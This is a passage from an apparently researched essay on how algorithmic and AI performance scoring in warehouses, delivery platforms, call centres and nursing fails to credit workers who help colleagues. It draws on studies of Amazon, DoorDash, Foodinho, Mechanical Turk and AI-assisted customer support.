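An algorithm can also undervalue people's work without making them less motivated to do it. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated each worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, with a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

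| Manager | Workers rated advanced | Average bonus per round | Motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

The rule-based AI cut bonuses by about 40%, yet workers found it as fair as the human managers and stayed about as motivated. Workers rated lower than they had rated themselves felt that a human's evaluation was unfair, but this reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in an impersonal system's decision. The other AI cut bonuses by about 60%, and workers found it less fair and lost some motivation. It is unclear whether the larger cut or the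 way the AI rated people caused this.

The workers could not communicate with each other, so the experiment can't show whether they would have become less helpful. Its results are compatible with those of Granulo and colleagues, whose online workers also did their own task just as well under an algorithm. An employer who checks only output and motivation could conclude that new evaluation software has done no harm, even if people have started to help each other less.

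Dong and colleagues worry that AI management could make underpayment easier by weakening the reactions that normally limit it. The same might happen when a score leaves out help. Ana might be annoyed enough to complain if a supervisor overlooked her lesson with Tomas, and the supervisor could then change her rating. But if she accepts a low score from software as how the system works, the depot may never find out what was left out. This is speculative, because the players were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes, and people whose rent depends on a score may protest much sooner.

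## What happens in warehouses?

Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case. When workers there give help that nobody assigned, it usually appears in the record as a gap between scans, and a manager decides whether the gap counts against them. Some workers say their managers accept their explanations and others say theirs don't, but there are no public figures on how often either happens.

### From a scan to a dismissal

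A worker starts a shift by scanning their badge, which links every later scan to them. A picker then scans a container, a shelf location and an item, over and over. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for labour, Amazon uses these records to measure three things:

- Rate is the number of tasks per hour. In warehouses with robots, workers told the committee of expected rates of up to 450 items an hour for picking and 350 for stowing, which means putting items into storage.
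- Takt time is the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and another had to average seven.
- Inactive time is time without recorded work. Amazon calls it "unknown idle time" or "time off task".

The 13-second average includes pauses. Someone who scans an item every 12 seconds while working can pause for about 42 minutes in nine working hours and still meet that average. Those minutes have to cover trips to the toilet, machine faults and any conversation with a colleague.

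Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the committee, Amazon says it bases expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week and adjusts for factors such as the season. The company told the committee in September 2024 that it compares people who do the same work at the same site and may discipline the slowest 5%, once they have worked there for 160 hours. It added that dismissals are rare. In 2020, the rule covered only people who also worked at half the expected rate or less, and the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

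When workers are judged against their colleagues' output, those who spend more time helping than their colleagues do fall behind. If everyone at a site spends 20 minutes a shift helping, the expected rate falls and no one is worse off, but if the others stop, the rate rises for anyone who still helps.

The rules on gaps have changed several times. The most detailed version is in Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, written for managers at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, dates the guidelines to 2019.

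| Date | Which gaps counted | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, JFK8 | Any period of at least five minutes away from tracked work | First written warning for a total of 30 to 59 minutes, final warning for 60 to 119 minutes in a day, dismissal for two hours or more in a day |
| June 2021, US operations | Time off task, averaged over a longer period than before | A conversation with a manager, meant to focus on problems with equipment or processes |
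| 2024, definitions Amazon gave the Senate committee | Unknown idle time: at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. Time off task: more than an hour of unknown idle time | A written warning, as in a December 2023 case that involved 34 minutes |

Under the 2019 rules, warnings also accumulated over 12 months, so three shifts with 30 minutes of time off task each could lead to dismissal. Each shift, managers had to identify the "top offender", the team member with the most time off task, and ask that person about each gap. Amazon paused discipline for slow work in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Later that year, workers at JFK8 alleged in court that the company had brought back its time-off-task policy, according to Fox Business' *Amazon reinstates policy that penalizes workers for taking too many breaks*.

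Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, announced the 2021 change in a message to staff. He wrote that the metric existed mainly to find problems with tools and only secondarily to identify underperforming employees. Insurance Journal (2021) reported the change and also reported that Washington state regulators had linked Amazon's monitoring and discipline to muscle and joint disorders at one warehouse. At least four US states have since passed laws on warehouse quotas, and France's data-protection authority has fined Amazon over its monitoring.

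### How help enters the record

If Ana had worked at JFK8 in 2019, both her lesson with Tomas and her time at the packing bench would have counted as gaps. Together they come to 45 minutes, which would have been enough for a first written warning if she had been the top offender that shift and her manager had not accepted her explanation. The warning template read, "Your customers and teammates count on you to remain on task."

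Her items-per-hour score would have been less of a threat to her. Her 72 items were 96% of the expected 75, far above the 50% threshold that Amazon used in 2020. A worker who helps a lot for one shift therefore seems to risk more from the rules on gaps than from formal discipline over speed. Managers may still pressure people who narrowly miss a rate. One worker said that even 99.6% counted as underperforming if the manager saw no excuse.

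That worker was one of 16 interviewed by Cheon and Erickson (2025) for *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a two-year ethnographic study of Amazon's fulfilment centres. The interviewees came from 16 sites in 12 US states. Cheon also followed three online communities of Amazon workers, starting in September 2020. The researchers did not observe work inside a warehouse or interview managers, so their account of managers comes from workers.

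Workers in the study distinguished direct labour, such as picking and packing, from indirect labour, which the scanners can't track. Official training is indirect. One worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand to explain why the computer showed her doing nothing. The code keeps training from looking like idleness, but the work still has no productivity rate.

Unassigned help has no such code. A picker who shows a neighbour how to handle a damaged label, clears a jammed conveyor or stays with someone who has fallen leaves a gap in their recorded work. Clark listed mechanical failures, process problems and conversations with a manager among the legitimate reasons for a gap. He said there were many more, but did not mention helping a colleague. Talking to other workers, however, counted as time off task, according to documents filed with the US labour board and cited in Privacy International's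 *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*.

The rules conflict most clearly over lifting. Amazon's safety policies require at least two people to lift items of 50 to 100 pounds, but the HELP Committee reports that a worker who leaves their station to help with a lift can accumulate unknown idle time. One worker asked how likely it was that anyone would risk time off task to come and help. This is the most direct testimony that the system penalises help, though the committee cites only one interview for it. Several other workers said that colleagues were often unavailable or that they didn't have time to wait for them.

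Brief favours are safer because, under the five-minute threshold used in 2019, a worker could leave for three minutes without creating a gap that counted. They still lower the worker's rate a little, since three minutes is enough time to handle about 15 items at 12 seconds each.

### Can a supervisor correct the record?

Managers can correct the record, and the 2019 guidelines instructed them to ask before disciplining anyone. A manager could deduct time for "true barriers", such as a fault in the tracking system, and had to consult human resources before issuing a warning. Eligible workers could then appeal to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers. The guidelines do not specify whether helping a colleague counts as a barrier, so Ana's warning would have depended on how her manager interpreted the phrase.

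Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described much the same process. One called it "bridging dead time": the worker explains a gap and the manager decides whether to excuse it. Another said managers sometimes believed him and sometimes gave him a warning. Several thought being on good terms with the manager helped. Managers in these warehouses therefore still use the kind of judgement that rewarded helpful people in older appraisals, but mostly to spare workers punishment. For example, a sympathetic manager can excuse Ana's 45 minutes but can't add Tomas's extra items to her rate.

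The HELP Committee describes a case from December 2023 in which a worker explained 48 minutes of idle time as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. A manager who wouldn't fully excuse trips to the toilet might not fully excuse time spent teaching a colleague either, although one case can't show what most managers do.

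Some workers told the committee that managers asked about gaps days or weeks after they happened, and two entries in Amazon's records show delays of more than ten days. Such delays make gaps harder to explain. Someone who has helped five people in the past fortnight may struggle to remember which of them they were helping during a particular gap. One worker kept a notebook to account for their time, and another used a timer on their watch.

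Managers also change records for their own benefit. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that managers edited workers' activity to hide hours that made their own figures look bad. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, describes how Amazon found similar behaviour while testing software that recommends how many people should work in each area. Some managers ignored the recommendations, and some sites hid hours by editing time records. An internal document listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the report's premise and says that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

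This software assigns staff and does not score them, but the dispute could still affect people who help. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that managers thought the system missed context, for instance by moving people away from areas that urgently needed them. If Amazon responds to hidden hours by restricting manual edits in general, managers might also lose the power to excuse an hour spent helping.

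### What workers did about their rates

Workers in the ethnography found ingenious ways to improve their rates. A stower with ten copies of the same book would scan one copy ten times and then shelve all ten together, which lowered his takt time. A picker with a printer on her cart printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them where she stood. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed among factory workers, who enjoyed beating a target and so produced more for their employer. Because most of the tricks keep rates high, the researchers doubt that Amazon will do much to stop them.

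Some tricks made the work worse for somebody else. A picker whose items were too spread out could log out of the scanner for about five minutes, until the system gave the route to another picker, then log back in and hope for a better one. The first picker's rate rose and a colleague had to walk further. No extra items left the warehouse, but the first picker would rank higher on items per hour.

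In the study's clearest example of mutual help, workers helped each other avoid being recorded as off task. A stower who needed a break would ask a friend at a nearby station to come over after two or three minutes and stow an item under the stower's name, which took the friend about 30 seconds. Workers who do this are evidently still willing to help each other, but the company gets little from it, and the friend's work appears in the stower's record.

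Help with the job itself seems to have been rarer. Workers seldom exchanged tips in person and relied on online communities to learn how the tracking worked. Cheon and Erickson attribute this to the pace of work and the distance between stations. However, they recruited all their interviewees from online communities, so the study probably overstates how much warehouse workers in general depend on these communities. Its evidence of isolation is still worrying, because workers kept apart all day may lose the protective effect of social contact that Granulo and colleagues found in their logistics survey.

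One interviewee had also worked as a process assistant, a role that included assigning pickers. She tried to vary people's work, but on busy days she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello. In that job, she said, "you have to stop trying to think of everyone as a person". This resembles the objectification that Granulo and colleagues found in their experiments, although a heavy workload could have the same effect without any software.

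Managers did not tolerate everything. They learned to spot headphones under hats and people hiding in the toilets, and one worker said friends had lost their jobs for sitting in the break room while clocked in. People in indirect roles couldn't rely on tricks with the scanner, so how they fared depended more on their managers.

### Pace, injuries and lifting alone

Less help may also lead to more injuries, which a productivity score would not measure. One worker told the HELP Committee that she had asked for help with a 90-pound item caught in a conveyor. Her managers refused and told her to hurry because she was missing her quota. She lifted it alone and suffered three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs. Even at a rate of 450 items an hour, a colleague who stopped to help her for two minutes would have handled only 15 fewer items.

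The committee mainly argues that Amazon's pace of work injures people. It calculates that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also describes Project Soteria, an internal study in which Amazon found that injury risk fell when it paused discipline for slow work and, separately, when it gave workers more time off. The project team asked to keep both policies, but senior leaders refused, partly because they were concerned about productivity.

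Amazon replies that Project Soteria was flawed and that it never used the study. The company says its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster, because it moved products closer to customers and removed steps from the process. It also points out that a judge in Washington state threw out citations against it and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* reported that the state was appealing, but Amazon says the ruling was upheld.

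The fall in injuries is good evidence that fast delivery need not injure more people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of individual rates, because better-designed workstations could have reduced injuries by more than the pace added. The committee's 135 interviews show that some workers lifted heavy items alone to keep up their rates, but not how common this was, because the workers came forward to describe their experiences and those with bad ones had more reason to do so. This is a bigger problem than Amazon's objection that the interviews represent a tiny share of its workforce, since 135 randomly chosen workers would be quite informative.

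### What two factories add

Two factory studies help separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being counted. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile-phone factory in China where managers could easily see the production lines. Workers had developed better ways to do their tasks and showed them to newcomers, but hid them when managers were near. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines as an experiment, output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%.

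The curtains hid the workers from managers but not from each other, and the factory could still count the phones. Workers could therefore share methods while the factory measured their output, at least when it compared whole lines. A curtain would do less for a picker with an individual rate, because the scanner would still record the gap between scans. The study makes a good case for scoring a team's output and giving its members some privacy, though it did not compare team scores with individual ones.

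Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, studied an Indian garment factory that introduced electronic tags to count each worker's output in real time. Workers turned the numbers into a game that each played alone. Productivity rose on simple garments and fell on complex ones, where the count was a poor measure of the work and the game became discouraging. An employer who tested such a system only on simple tasks would therefore overestimate its benefits. The researchers didn't measure how much workers helped each other, so their results can't show whether workers who were absorbed in their own numbers had less time for their colleagues.

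Few studies have measured how much workers help each other before and after a workplace introduces a rate system. When Amazon paused discipline for slow work in March 2020, researchers could have measured whether helping changed, but the results would have been hard to interpret because the pandemic was keeping people apart and managers were issuing more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Researchers would also have had to observe or interview the workers, because more unassigned help would have looked much like more idleness in Amazon's own data.

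## What happens in platform work?

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms record how workers deal with customers and with the app, but not how they deal with each other. A warehouse manager can ask a worker about a gap between scans, but a platform courier often has nobody to explain a delay to, and their score affects which jobs they see next.

### What goes into a courier's score

In *Dasher Ratings Explained*, the American delivery company DoorDash describes what it records about each courier. Ride-hailing platforms keep similar records, but for trips instead of deliveries.

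| Measure | How DoorDash calculates it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | Average of the last 100 ratings, from one to five stars | 4.2 |
| Completion rate | Share of the last 100 accepted orders that the courier finished | 90% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of the last 100 offers that the courier accepted | None |
| On-time rate | Share of the last 100 offers that the courier completed by the time first shown | None, but repeated lateness can cost the courier their account |
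| Quality rate (some areas only) | Share of the last 100 orders without a verified problem, with serious problems counting more | None, but repeated serious problems can cost the courier their account |
| Recent orders | Number completed in the last 30 days | None |

In much of the United States, DoorDash couriers earn points on six performance measures, and the total determines whether they have silver, gold or platinum status. According to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*, higher status brings priority for high-paying orders, and platinum couriers can expect the shortest average waits between offers. If 21 of a courier's latest hundred customer ratings were one star and the rest were five, the courier's customer rating would fall below 4.2.

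Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery platform Glovo, scored its riders and let those with higher scores book time slots first, according to the *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l.*, a summary by the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, of its 2021 decision. If riders with high scores took every slot, the others got no work, as Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* explains. Feedback made up 20% of the score, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to contest an automated decision. Foodinho's general manager told a Milan court that the company had since abolished the incentive system and deleted its old shift data, in a hearing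 reported by LaPresse (2026).

Every measure in the table concerns a courier's own orders, so none of them records help given to a colleague. Suppose a courier spends 20 minutes helping another who has fallen off a bicycle. If the first courier has paused the app, the only trace may be one fewer order that month. If an offer times out, DoorDash counts it as declined, which can lower the acceptance rate by one percentage point until another 100 offers have come in. Dropping an accepted order can lower the completion rate in the same way. DoorDash excuses couriers who can't finish an order for reasons outside their control, such as an emergency, but its guidance doesn't specify whether somebody else's emergency counts.

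### Does extra service to customers pay?

Some extra-role work on platforms can improve a rating. A driver who carries a passenger's shopping to the door, for example, may get five stars for it. But no one rates drivers for warning a colleague about a scam, advising them on a route or helping them after an accident.

Even the reward for extra service is uncertain. Customers don't always leave a rating, and five stars is the most they can give. A courier who already gets five stars for ordinary deliveries gains nothing by doing more, except perhaps fewer bad ratings on difficult days.

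Research on whether algorithmic management changes how helpful service workers are has found effects in both directions. *Linking perceived algorithmic management and app-workers' prosocial service behaviors* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 431 Chinese ride-hailing drivers over four waves of data collection. Drivers who perceived more algorithmic management felt more competent, but less autonomous and less connected to others. The study tested whether these feelings affected how engaged drivers were in their work and, through that, how helpful they were. The total indirect effect was not significant. The gains and losses may have cancelled out, though the study can't rule out a modest effect either way. When the algorithm was more transparent, the gain in competence was larger and the two losses were smaller.

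*Challenge or Hindrance?* (2024) surveyed 660 drivers and couriers in China once, through an online questionnaire. Workers who saw the platform's control as a challenge that helped them grow reported more extra service (regression coefficient 0.32), while those who saw it as an obstacle reported less (−0.30). The questionnaire measured how workers felt about algorithmic control, not how much of it they faced, so the results can't show whether stricter scoring would improve service.

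Both studies also relied on workers' reports about themselves, so they share the same-source problem of research on managers' ratings. Spreading the questions over four waves reduces the influence of a passing mood, but not of a lasting tendency to give favourable answers. Customer ratings or complaints from the platforms' records would have been a useful, though imperfect, check.

The usual questionnaire on helpful service has a third part, about cooperation with co-workers. *Challenge or Hindrance?* left it out because the researchers thought cooperation was less relevant when platforms assign tasks to individuals. The study therefore doesn't measure cooperation, and neither do the platforms' scores. But the researchers also asked whether platform workers told each other about good experiences at work, and engagement was more strongly linked to extra service among those who reported doing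 so more. Colleagues evidently matter to these workers, even though each delivers alone.

### How a delay becomes the courier's fault

Customers often judge couriers by what they see on a map. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who used Chinese food-delivery platforms. When a courier's dot stopped moving, customers took it as a sign that the courier was idle or busy with another order, and many treated the estimated arrival time as a promise. But the courier might be waiting for the restaurant to finish cooking, following a route that combined several orders, or passing through an area without a signal.

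One courier said that customers always contacted him, wherever the problem had started, because he was the easiest person to reach. After a complaint, some Chinese platforms can find the courier at fault by default and impose a fine. A courier can therefore lose money because of a restaurant's delay.

Couriers respond by managing how they look on the map. Some keep their stops as short as possible, or move a little when they have been still for too long. One followed the app's suggested route instead of a shortcut he knew, because the shortcut went through places where his dot would disappear from the map. Others delivered an order that looked late before a closer one that didn't. This takes effort that they could have put into delivering faster.

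It also gives couriers a reason not to stop for each other. A waiting customer can't tell whether a courier has pulled over to help a colleague with a flat tyre or to smoke. Meng and colleagues' participants wanted platforms to show the reason for a delay, such as a wait at the restaurant. This would protect couriers from blame for slow kitchens, but they would still have to explain a roadside stop themselves.

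The interviews can't show how often such misunderstandings lead to penalties, and customers aren't always wrong. One courier admitted that some colleagues take on so many orders that they follow very winding routes. Some customers also doubted the map, and some couriers didn't change their behaviour in response to it. Penalties for complaints also differ between platforms, so couriers on more lenient ones may worry less.

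A platform can remove some of this unfairness with data it already has. DoorDash discards customer ratings below five stars when, for example, the courier had a long wait at the restaurant, the weather was extreme, or the delivery was late because the app had combined several orders. Some couriers can also dispute a late delivery. DoorDash's examples don't include helping a colleague, but it could presumably make the same allowance for a courier who stopped at an accident, if somebody confirmed it. Italy's data-protection authority has ordered Foodinho to prevent improper and discriminatory uses of customer feedback, most recently in a November 2024 decision described in Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

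### What platform workers do for each other

Platform workers help each other a good deal, mostly through channels that the platform doesn't run. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) describes Chinese couriers who talk between busy periods and in groups on WeChat, a messaging app, where experienced couriers share their tricks. One woman said she would have had to quit if another courier hadn't helped her with an order that was too heavy for her to carry. The platform benefited because she stayed, but the courier who helped her got no credit for it.

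In Indonesia, app-based workers have set up mutual-aid groups and invested in rest stops for one another, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022). These groups often form among people who share a language or home region, so newcomers from elsewhere may find it harder to get help. Online forums are open to more people, but *Gig2Gether* (2025), which reviews research on them, notes that loosely organised general forums are a poor way to work out how a platform's algorithm behaves.

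The most detailed evidence comes from online task work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, businesses and researchers post small jobs, such as labelling an image, and workers choose which to do. The site gives workers no way to talk to each other. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, interviewed 118 workers in India and surveyed workers on four such platforms, including Mechanical Turk. They found that workers helped each other open accounts, avoid scams, find well-paid tasks and trustworthy clients, and do the tasks.

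One worker, Anand, kept a handwritten list of keyboard shortcuts and search commands taped to the wall by his desk. His friend Raja had written it for him and spent long hours teaching him. Two other friends talked on the phone all night to keep each other awake and motivated while they worked. The platform recorded neither the lessons nor the phone calls. Good advice could still raise the learner's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that clients accept, just as Ana's lesson raised Tomas's pick rate. This mattered because workers with an approval rate in the low nineties could not get most tasks.

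To see how news of work spread, Gray and colleagues posted a quick, well-paid task and asked the 4,856 people who did it how they had found it. Forums accounted for 41.3% and searching the site for 36.0%. Direct help with tasks was less common. Only about 10% of survey respondents said they would typically ask a forum, friend or relative about instructions they didn't understand.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, asked 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers to name other workers they communicated with. Only 13.4% had a recorded connection, although 59.1% used at least one forum. The 13.4% figure is probably too low, because two workers had to exchange nicknames before either could record the link. Connected workers had an average approval rate of 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the rest. The difference may be because advice made them better at the work,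 or because more committed workers join forums.

Helping others mostly takes time, and platforms that pay per task don't pay for time spent teaching. Helpers can also lose a good task by telling others about it. Many workers accept this because they expect something in return. In one group of about 150 friends, members alerted each other whenever good work appeared, so whoever was awake searched for everyone. Workers outside such groups may lose out, since connected workers tended to find Yin and colleagues' own task earlier. If that is typical, some of the best-paid work is gone before isolated workers see it.

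Competition could weaken these exchanges. Under Foodinho's old ranking, a rider who taught a colleague how to score higher might have lost a slot to that colleague. Bicycle messengers paid on commission also reported helping each other less than other messengers did. But many platform workers still help people who compete with them for jobs.

Clients don't always benefit when workers help each other. A researcher who pays for independent survey answers gets worse data if respondents discuss their answers. A platform that rewarded all help equally would encourage some that its clients don't want. Gray and colleagues suggest separating tasks that people may do together from tasks that need independent answers.

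### Does a platform owe credit for help it didn't buy?

A platform might reply that it buys single services from independent contractors. A customer who orders a meal pays for a delivery, not for the courier's advice to another courier, and the two couriers may work for rival platforms. Workers who help each other also get help in return. On this view, the score leaves out mutual help for the same reason it leaves out anything else contractors do in their own time.

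This argument about what the platform owes is reasonable if the workers really are contractors, but that is often in dispute. The Milan hearing took place because four riders are suing Foodinho to be recognised as employees or something close to it, and the EU's Platform Work Directive also deals with employment status. But the complaint that an algorithm took away credit for helping applies better to a courier firm that replaced its dispatchers with an app than to a platform that never had managers.

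The argument explains what the platform gains less well, because platforms constantly need newcomers who can do the work. *The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic management on work engagement* (Li, Zhan and Liu, 2025) cites a survey that put turnover in Chinese food delivery at 30% to 40% in 2024. If that is an annual rate, a platform with 1,000 couriers needs 300 to 400 new ones each year to stay the same size. The paper also cites figures from the delivery company Meituan, where 48% of couriers took orders on 30 days or fewer in 2023.

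Newcomers need teaching, and experienced workers do some of it unpaid. DoorDash recognises that newcomers need time to learn and offers them special perks for their first 50 deliveries, whatever their rating. Its help page also includes tips that experienced couriers use. But coaching a newcomer doesn't improve a courier's own rating. Mohasin, a Mechanical Turk worker whom Gray and colleagues interviewed, thought the platform depended on people like him: "If we are not here, MTurk is also not here." About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers in their survey had joined because a friend referred them.

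None of these studies measured what the unpaid teaching was worth. Mohasin had paid an institute 1,000 rupees, about $16 at the time, for an account and basic training, which suggests that newcomers valued the two together at roughly that much. A long lesson may never be worth the time it takes if the courier works only a few days, but a tip in a chat group takes a minute to write and can help everyone who reads it.

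Platforms can pay contractors for helping each other. LeadGenius, one of the four platforms that Gray and colleagues studied, had a chat tool for workers on the same task and paid team leaders and junior managers for the time they spent answering questions. This was a separate paid task, so nobody had to include it in a rating. Other platforms have little reason to do the same while workers answer such questions for free. If experienced workers stopped, a platform might notice more late orders and more newcomers giving up, but its records would not show why.

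## What happens in call centres, care work and offices?

In call centres, care work and offices, evaluation software mostly scores what people do for customers, patients or projects, and rarely credits what they do for colleagues. AI has made some of these scores much more detailed. A warehouse scanner only records that somebody handled an item, but a model can rate whether an agent sounded patient on a call. The model doesn't rate the agent's patience with a new colleague, because that happens outside the call.

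### How AI scores a call

Supervisors in call centres used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls, whereas AI software can assess all of them. The software records and transcribes each call, then checks the transcript, and sometimes the sound of the voice, against a list of criteria. Some criteria concern the script, such as whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity. Others concern tone, or an outcome such as a sale. One part of the software, sentiment analysis, uses people's words or voices to estimate how positive or negative they feel.

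Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on wills and estates, introduced an AI call-monitoring system in 2026. An OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass or fail results and a percentage score, according to Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. If 50 criteria counted equally, failing one would lower the score by two percentage points. The firm uses the system partly to find ways for staff to sell more, although many callers have recently lost a relative. The Co-op describes the AI as a support tool that doesn't make decisions. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that employees and unions are concerned about such intensive monitoring.

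Constant recording seems to be common in British call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers at several call centres. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said sentiment scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

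Neither figure necessarily holds for call centres in general. The article doesn't give a response rate or explain how workers came to take part. If the researchers found them through unions, people who worry about monitoring may have been more likely to answer. The 81.3% also refers to recording, so the share of agents under sentiment analysis could be lower. The 40% is an upper limit and comes from representatives' accounts, not payslips. For an agent who earns a fifth of their pay in bonuses, it would amount to 8% of total pay, which is still enough to make people careful.

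Many agents don't know what lowers their scores, and some have told their representatives about unexplained drops. Managers and software suppliers typically say that the software analyses only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspect that it also picks up tone and may penalise certain accents or neurodivergent staff. In a 2024 Communication Workers Union survey of telecoms and finance workers, reported in the union's *T&FS*, 87% didn't know what data their employer collected about them. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where agents could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In other call centres, a review is hard to get.

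### Does coaching a colleague count?

Call-scoring software assesses conversations with customers, so an agent's score leaves out any coaching they give colleagues. If an agent spends ten minutes between calls showing a newcomer how to calm an angry caller, the newcomer's scores may rise, but the agent's scores won't reflect the lesson.

The lesson may also count against the agent, depending on what else the employer measures. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company tracked each agent's average time to finish a chat, the share of chats resolved, and customer satisfaction. Managers estimated that bonuses for hitting individual targets, such as chats per hour, made up 20% to 40% of agents' pay.

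Average handling time excludes the time between chats, so coaching wouldn't affect it. Coaching would lower chats per hour, though, if the employer divided by all paid hours. An agent who normally handles 2.4 chats an hour, about the average at this company, would drop to 2.25 after half an hour of coaching in an eight-hour shift. That loss is small, but it could make an agent who was just above a target miss it.

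An employer could protect the coaching of colleagues by rewarding short handling times and ignoring chats per hour, but agents would then have a reason to hurry customers. Choosing between these two measures cannot protect both coaching and patience with customers.

Coaching was officially the managers' job at this company. They met each agent individually every week, for instance to explain a new software bug. AI scoring could improve these meetings because, as Pannini and Benassi point out, analysing every call makes it easier to find out what an agent needs to learn. But the scoring gives agents no reason to advise each other, and the randomised trial of paired sales agents showed that such advice can be valuable.

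### When the best agents train the software

Support agents can now also help colleagues without speaking to them. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave many of its agents an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant could therefore suggest a good agent's way of asking questions or calming a customer to hundreds of others.

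On average, the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15%, from just under 2 to about 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents who had the assistant and two months on the job did as well as agents who had more than six months but no assistant. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Two findings suggest that the assistant spread the methods of the best agents. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, and when the assistant was out of service, agents who had used it still did better than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from it. The company didn't assign access at random, so the researchers compared agents who got the assistant at different times. A small randomised pilot, with about 50 workers, gave similar results.

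The top agents' bonuses depended on their own chats, and none of the company's measures credited them for what the assistant learned from those chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that where conversations become training data, a worker's productivity "also includes the AI training data they produce", and suggest that pay may need to reward it. Like Ana's lesson with Tomas, this contribution showed up in colleagues' figures, though it isn't citizenship behaviour in the usual sense because the agents were only doing their ordinary work.

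Top agents could even lose money when their colleagues improve, partly by copying them. Managers told the researchers that firms often raise targets when too many agents meet them, so a top agent whose output had hardly changed would find a bonus harder to earn. The researchers had no pay data, so they couldn't check whether this happened.

The company has its own reasons to reward its best agents, because the assistant learns from their chats. These agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this made their chats slightly worse, so they may produce fewer new solutions for later versions to learn from. Brynjolfsson said in HR Brew's *Preparing for generative AI's impact on productivity may include rethinking performance management* (2023) that top employees are more valuable than before, and told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a smart company will pay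 and keep them so that the system can go on learning. It is harder to decide how much to pay them, because the study covered only one assistant, and measuring the value of the best agents' chats would require training another assistant without those chats.

A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, found a similar pattern with a newer model (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The company randomly gave some of its chat agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. On average, the assistant made service faster and raised customer ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents benefited most. Among the top fifth of agents, using the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to come back with the same problem.

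Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted the way top agents worked, because the ones who used it spent longer away from the chat. Alibaba had trained the assistant partly on service chats, so some of these agents may have helped train the tool that lowered their ratings. A manager who looked only at ratings would see the gap between agents narrow and might conclude that the best agents no longer mattered much.

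### Comfort in under 15 minutes

Nurses who advise patients by phone have described the conflict between speed and patience with more at stake. Seven current and former nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, told The Markup (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026) that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism, and that call time counts towards their monthly scores. They also said that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice.

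One nurse was talking to an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of a lower score and a reprimand. If an employer scores both empathy and call length, workers are safest when they sound warm and keep the call short.

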